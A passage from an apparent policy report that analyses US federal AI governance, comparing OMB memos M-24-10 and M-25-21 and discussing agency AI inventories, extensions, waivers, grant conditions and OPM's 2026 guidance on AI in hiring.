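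The previous year's inventory had 710 uses. Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, wrote in *AI in Action* (2025) that agencies had more than doubled their AI use in a year. The new inventory does not fully support that claim because, as FedScoop's *Federal government discloses more than 1,700 AI use cases* (2024) points out, it included projects still in development and others that agencies had already retired, and OMB had expanded the reporting process. Still, reported uses rose from 571 to 1,110 among the 11 agencies that GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared, so the increase did not come only from more agencies reporting.

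The uneven shares are harder to interpret. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, and its spokesperson told Nextgov that many of its uses were medical devices cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (*VA accounts for majority of all agencies’ safety- and rights-impacting AI*, 2025). The department had also written its own guide to the two categories, with examples and reasons. Health and Human Services does different work, which may explain some of the gap between 63% and 1%. But M-24-10 left agencies to decide what counted as "a principal basis" for a decision, so some of the gap may come from how strictly each agency interpreted that phrase.

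### Extensions for most of the affected uses

The CIO Council, which brings together agencies' chief information officers, counted 227 rights- or safety-impacting uses in its *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). It reported that OMB had granted 206 of them, about nine in ten, extensions of up to a year past the December deadline. Martorana wrote a month after the deadline that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases".

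Agencies most often asked for more time to carry out independent evaluations, mitigate emerging risks and complete impact assessments. OMB considered why they had missed the deadline, how they would limit the risks in the meantime, and what would happen to critical services if the AI went offline. The number of extensions meant that the order to comply or stop using the AI had little immediate effect. That number does not by itself show that OMB was lax, because suddenly switching off a hospital's diagnostic software, for example, could endanger patients. OMB rescinded M-24-10 four months after the deadline, before any full-year extension could run out.

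The council said that the inventory also showed where officers had waived particular safeguards, but it gave no total for waivers.

Martorana reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the rights- or safety-impacting uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. These figures are consistent with the large number of extensions, since a use could need one for a single missing safeguard. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had an established way to appeal, opt out or both. Some of the rest may have been exempt or not yet in service, so they were not necessarily all violations.

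All of these percentages are based on agencies' own reports. A completed assessment could have been perfunctory, and an appeals process could exist without many people knowing about it. The figures also do not show how many tools agencies switched off because of the memo, or how often testing led them to fix a tool.

### Gaps in the agencies' records

The 2024 inventory gave outsiders some useful facts. Veterans Affairs disclosed that its Care Assessment Needs score, which sorts patients by risk, used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. Researchers could then at least ask whether the score treated some groups of veterans differently.

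Many other answers were missing. Das and colleagues found that agencies left the question on demographic variables blank in 57.6% of the entries where an answer was required. The Justice Department never answered a required question about whether its AI used personally identifiable information. It also classed LexisNexis Accurint as rights-impacting but left the impact assessment question blank, so the public cannot tell whether anyone did the assessment. Across the whole inventory, agencies reported complete documentation for only 17.2% of entries.

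The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said it had done more than the memo required. Where its own policies differed from M-24-10, DHS (2024) wrote, "we met the higher standard". Six weeks later, the department's inspector general published an audit with 20 recommendations. According to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025), the auditors credited the department with appointing a chief AI officer and setting up working groups, but found that it had never made a plan to carry out its 2020 AI strategy. They also found it unclear when AI that might affect privacy or rights needed a privacy compliance review. Biometric Update reported that the department had documented 13 AI uses at least a year late and had no standard process for checking that its AI complied with federal rules. Officials agreed with the findings.

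Both accounts can be partly true, because a department can adopt strict rules and still lack the means to check that its bureaus follow them. These reports' findings concern policies, reviews and record-keeping, so they are better evidence about the department's oversight than about whether any particular tool was unfair or unsafe.

### Federal money without AI conditions

Some commenters asked OMB to extend its safeguards to state and local governments running federally funded programmes, partly by attaching conditions to the money. OMB replied that the statutes and Biden's order concerned agencies' own use of AI. It only encouraged agencies to consider the safeguards when they set criteria for awards.

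*One Bad NOFO* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) describes how some housing officials used security cameras with facial recognition to track their own tenants. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had paid for the cameras to reduce crime in public housing, and the grant's terms did not prohibit this use. The department banned automated surveillance in later grants.

To see how often agencies set such terms, Bateyko and Levy collected 40,514 notices of funding opportunities, the documents that invite applications for grants, from 2009 to 2024. They searched the notices for AI terms, read the matches, and found 407 that funded AI or encouraged applicants to use it. Only nine of those had criteria or restrictions specific to AI. One, from the Library of Congress, prohibited the use of generative AI to produce educational materials. For 25 of the 407, OMB's rules might have required extra safeguards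 if an agency had used the AI itself, for example to predict whether people on probation would reoffend.

Most of the period predates M-24-10, so the nine notices are better evidence of how agencies usually make grants than of the effect of OMB's encouragement. The collection also lacks some major research funders, including the National Science Foundation. Bateyko and Levy found more direct evidence in 22 agencies' compliance plans, only two of which mentioned grants or financial assistance, both in passing. They also found one notice from January 2025, outside their main sample, in which the National Institute of Justice required applicants studying AI in criminal justice to identify risks to safety and rights, in language that drew on the memo.

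## What did the 2025 replacement keep, and what did it change?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he returned to office in January 2025. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion memo on purchasing, M-24-18. OMB director Vought signed the replacement for M-24-10 on 3 April, ten days late. This memo, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI, and a second memo of the same date, M-25-22, covers how they buy it.

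M-24-10 stayed in force between January and April. Revoking Biden's order did not undo agencies' actions under it, as Brookings notes, and the memo also rested on two statutes. But OMB now had orders to rewrite the memo, so agencies with extensions were working towards safeguards that might change before their extra time ran out.

M-25-22 applies to AI purchases that agencies put out to tender from October 2025. Contracts must ensure that high-impact AI meets M-25-21's safeguards, and agencies should buy American AI as far as they can. Vendors may not train commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. Brookings contrasts this ban with the Biden purchasing memo, but M-24-10 already directed agencies to consider contract terms with the same effect.

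OMB added another purchasing rule in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies so that contracts for large language models require compliance with its principles. One principle, according to GovExec (2025), is that models must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The memo expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

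### The two memos compared

M-25-21 is about a third shorter than M-24-10. It keeps the earlier memo's definition of AI, its exclusion of national security systems and its exemption of intelligence agencies from the safeguards.

| | Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Chief AI officer | Every agency | Every agency |
| Kept | Governance board | CFO Act agencies | CFO Act agencies |
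| Kept | Use case inventory | Yearly and public | Yearly and public |
| Kept | Waivers | Chief AI officer decides, certifies yearly; agency publishes a summary | The same |
| Kept | AI without the safeguards | Agency must stop using it | Agency must stop using it |
| Changed | Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Changed | Minimum practices | Nine for both categories, six more for rights | Seven |
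| Changed | Presumed uses | 28 entries, where AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome | 15 entries, where AI is "a principal basis" for a decision or action |
| Changed | Determinations | Chief AI officer decides after a risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official" notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| Changed | Officer's minimum grade outside CFO Act agencies | GS-15 | GS-14 |
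| Changed | Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026, with no provision for extensions |
| Dropped | Tests for disparities between demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not required |
| Dropped | Notice of adverse decisions | Required for rights-impacting AI | Not required |
| Dropped | Opt-out | Required where practicable for rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | Not required |
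| Added | Exemption for pilots | None | Yes, on conditions |
| Added | Cost analysis | Not required | Required |
| Added | Signature accepting the risk | Not required | Required |

OMB also revised the chief AI officer's role. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". But they still have to oversee compliance, and only they can grant waivers.

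### From fifteen safeguards to seven

The seven practices are testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, operator training, human oversight, appeals, and a way for the public to give feedback. OMB cut less than the drop from fifteen practices suggests, because it merged some of the old requirements. Independent review, for example, is now part of the impact assessment. Because there is now a single list, AI that affects only safety also needs an appeals process and a feedback option, which M-24-10 did not require.

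Several of the surviving safeguards are weaker. M-25-21 requires testing and a plan for reducing risks but, unlike M-24-10, does not make use of the AI depend on the test result. It replaces the yearly human review with a "periodic" one, "where feasible". Agencies no longer have to consult affected communities, but they must let users and the public submit feedback "where appropriate".

OMB also dropped the rule against using AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks. An official must now sign the impact assessment to accept the risk, after seeing any comments from an independent reviewer. OMB encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the results of the programme using the AI. A signature makes a named person responsible, and a programme manager may understand the tool better than a chief AI officer, but that manager also has the most to gain from deploying it.

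The earlier example of a benefits agency that scores claims for fraud shows how the rules on discrimination testing changed. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants in one racial group and 8% in another. M-24-10 would have required the agency to test for such gaps and reduce harmful ones. Under M-25-21, the agency must describe any data on protected characteristics, record plans to deal with expected harms such as unlawful discrimination, and monitor for possible breaches of civil rights law. It does not have to compare the groups' error rates, so it might never discover the gap.

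The 2025 replacement exempts pilots from all seven practices if they are limited in "scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies them. OMB set no maximum size or length. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people choose whether to take part. M-24-10 had encouraged pilots as a last stage of testing but gave them no general exemption.

### A narrower presumption

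OMB removed several purposes from the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, including protecting elections, detecting cheating by students, measuring emotions or deception, copying a person's voice or likeness without consent, and advising on child custody. AI used for these purposes can still be high-impact, but agencies no longer start by presuming that it is. Fraud detection, hiring and most law enforcement uses remain on the list.

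M-25-21 rewords the presumption in a nearly circular way. For listed uses under M-24-10, the "principal basis" test applied only when an agency tried to rebut the presumption. M-25-21's list covers only AI that already "serves as a principal basis". Read literally, this means an agency that doubts its tool meets the test has no presumption to rebut. Elsewhere, though, OMB calls the listed categories "automatically presumed to be high-impact" and requires written documentation to take a use out of them.

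Rebutting the presumption has also become easier. An official other than the chief AI officer can now make the decision and notify the officer, who may overrule it. M-25-21 does not specifically require a risk assessment for this decision. Under its main text, the officer sends determinations to OMB on request, but its closing table of deadlines lists them as something agencies must report. Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination.

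### Continuity and loss

Brookings concluded that OMB had chosen "not to dismantle that architecture but instead to reinforce it". Its article wrongly dates both memos to 15 April and the compliance deadline to 15 April 2026. It also treats public disclosure of waivers as new, although M-24-10 already required a public summary of each waiver. These errors do not invalidate the argument, but the article also omits the loss of disparity testing, adverse-decision notices and the opt-out, which is a more serious problem.

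Friedler and Selbst also find "a surprising degree of continuity", but they give those losses much more attention. They argue that a government with thousands of AI uses needs something between broad principles and separate rules for each tool, whichever party is in power. They add that some of the same officials served in more than one administration, and that OMB probably did not want to repeat drafting a memo and taking public comments.

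Congress had required OMB to issue guidance and agencies to publish inventories and compliance plans, so keeping these in 2025 is weak evidence that the two administrations agreed. Keeping the chief AI officers and minimum safeguards is stronger evidence, because those came from the order that Trump had revoked. OMB also kept the requirement that agencies stop using non-compliant AI.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, also saw a growing consensus. He told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that the new memos were "a refinement and iteration of what was already in place", so agencies had no reason to throw out their existing work (IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*).

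The replacement changed more for people affected by AI. A claimant whom the fraud tool wrongly flags may still get a human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". But M-25-21 does not require the agency to tell the claimant that AI contributed to the refusal, and people are less likely to challenge a tool they do not know about. Losing the opt-out would affect someone who wanted a human alternative to an AI system, such as an automated identity check, unless another rule provided one. It would not affect the claimant, because M-24-10 already exempted AI used solely to detect fraud.

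Friedler and Selbst admit that it is hard to tell why some cuts were made, because whoever edited the memo clearly wanted it shorter. For example, M-24-10 mentioned monitoring for discrimination separately from general monitoring, and merging the two could have been simple editing. They still think the narrowing was deliberate, partly because the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear. Brevity is an even poorer explanation for dropping the notices and the opt-out, since nothing else in M-25-21 serves the same purpose.

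Friedler and Selbst also point to Executive Order 14281, in which Trump rejected disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group much more than others without adequate justification. They say the order misstates current law. It could still influence how agencies apply M-25-21, which ties discrimination to what is already illegal. An official who follows the order might see no legal problem in the fraud tool's 4% and 8% error rates if nobody intended the difference.

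### The 2025 inventories and the April 2026 deadline

Agencies were due to publish their 2025 inventories on 2 December, but the administration moved the date to 28 January 2026 because of a 43-day government shutdown. The combined inventory lists 3,611 uses, 445 of which agencies classed as high-impact (GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026)). GovExec calculated a 105% increase on the previous year, using OMB's first count of 1,757. The increase was 69% from the final 2024 total of 2,133.

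Part of that increase came from changes in reporting. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, mostly because it began to list research and development projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The other agencies together still added more than 1,000 uses.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Uses in the categories that need safeguards | 351 | 445 |
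| Share of all uses | 16% | 12% |
| Of these, at Veterans Affairs | 145 | 215 |
| At all other agencies | 206 | 230 |

The falling share does not prove that agencies were avoiding the safeguards, because the categories changed between the two years and NASA's research projects enlarged the total while adding almost nothing to the high-impact count. It is more revealing that agencies presumed another 110 uses were high-impact and then determined that they were not, often because the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, called that test "extremely narrow".

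Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the seven practices in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around that date, with some adding detail and others removing the high-impact label from particular uses. Removing a label may correct a mistake, but it also removes the duty to comply. Agencies marked about 9% of all uses in the inventory as retired. That figure includes all kinds of AI and all reasons for retirement, so it doesn't show how many tools agencies shut down because of the deadline.

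Waivers are similarly hard to count. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) required agencies to report information about them, but neither GovExec nor FedScoop gives a total. Friedler told FedScoop that some agencies had published less than the year before. Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of the high-impact uses, had previously described how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses of AI, but its new entries gave less detail about this. She acknowledged that the department might be taking the same care without describing it publicly.

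The Department of Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer wider powers. Its October 2026 policy lets the officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on particular uses (FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026)). M-25-21 bans no use by name, so if the officer waived a departmental ban, no OMB ban would automatically take its place. OMB's own conditions still apply to waivers of the seven practices.

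### How the definition decided the hiring rules

M-25-21 was still the governing policy on 27 August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies how to apply it to recruitment. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) encourages agencies to use AI throughout hiring and advises that many common uses, including screening résumés, checking minimum qualifications and summarising candidates, are generally not high-impact. However, M-25-21 lists "pre-employment screening" among the uses presumed to be high-impact.

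OPM wanted to speed up hiring, which took 87 days on average against a target of 80. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies were treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

If an official independently reviews the applicant's documents, weighs them against the job's requirements and decides accordingly, OPM considers that review to be the justification for the decision. The AI summary is then not a principal basis, and the agency can skip the seven practices once an official has documented the determination. Other duties still apply, including veterans' preference, access for disabled applicants and privacy law.

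OPM requires agencies to treat an AI use as high-impact if officials merely approve what the AI produces, or repeat its reasons for rejecting someone without checking them against the application. For résumé screening, the official must consider the whole application, and the agency must check samples of the tool's work for accuracy, paying particular attention to decisions that would remove an applicant. OPM applies similar reasoning to AI that scores and ranks candidates. Among other conditions, an official must review the scoring plan.

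In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but objected to the result. He argued that a tool that assesses candidates and makes recommendations will probably have a large effect on who gets the job, yet it may need none of the safeguards. If the tool were classified as high-impact, the agency could still use it as long as it tested it, assessed its effects and monitored it.

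It is also hard to meet OPM's conditions and save time. Suppose 400 people apply for a post and each application takes ten minutes to read. Reading them all takes an official about 67 hours, so the AI summaries save little time. Relying on the summaries instead would save most of those hours, but by OPM's own reasoning it would make the tool high-impact. The written record may look much the same either way, and the agency has to decide which of the two its staff are doing.

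M-24-10 might have led to the same answer, because it also let the chief AI officer exempt a hiring tool that was not a principal basis for decisions. Friedler, who contributed to that memo, now thinks the phrase "principal basis" makes little technical sense, because AI usually informs a person rather than deciding alone. She told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would extend the safeguards to résumé screeners and to many of the minor document tools that Stanford RegLab had wanted to keep out in 2023.
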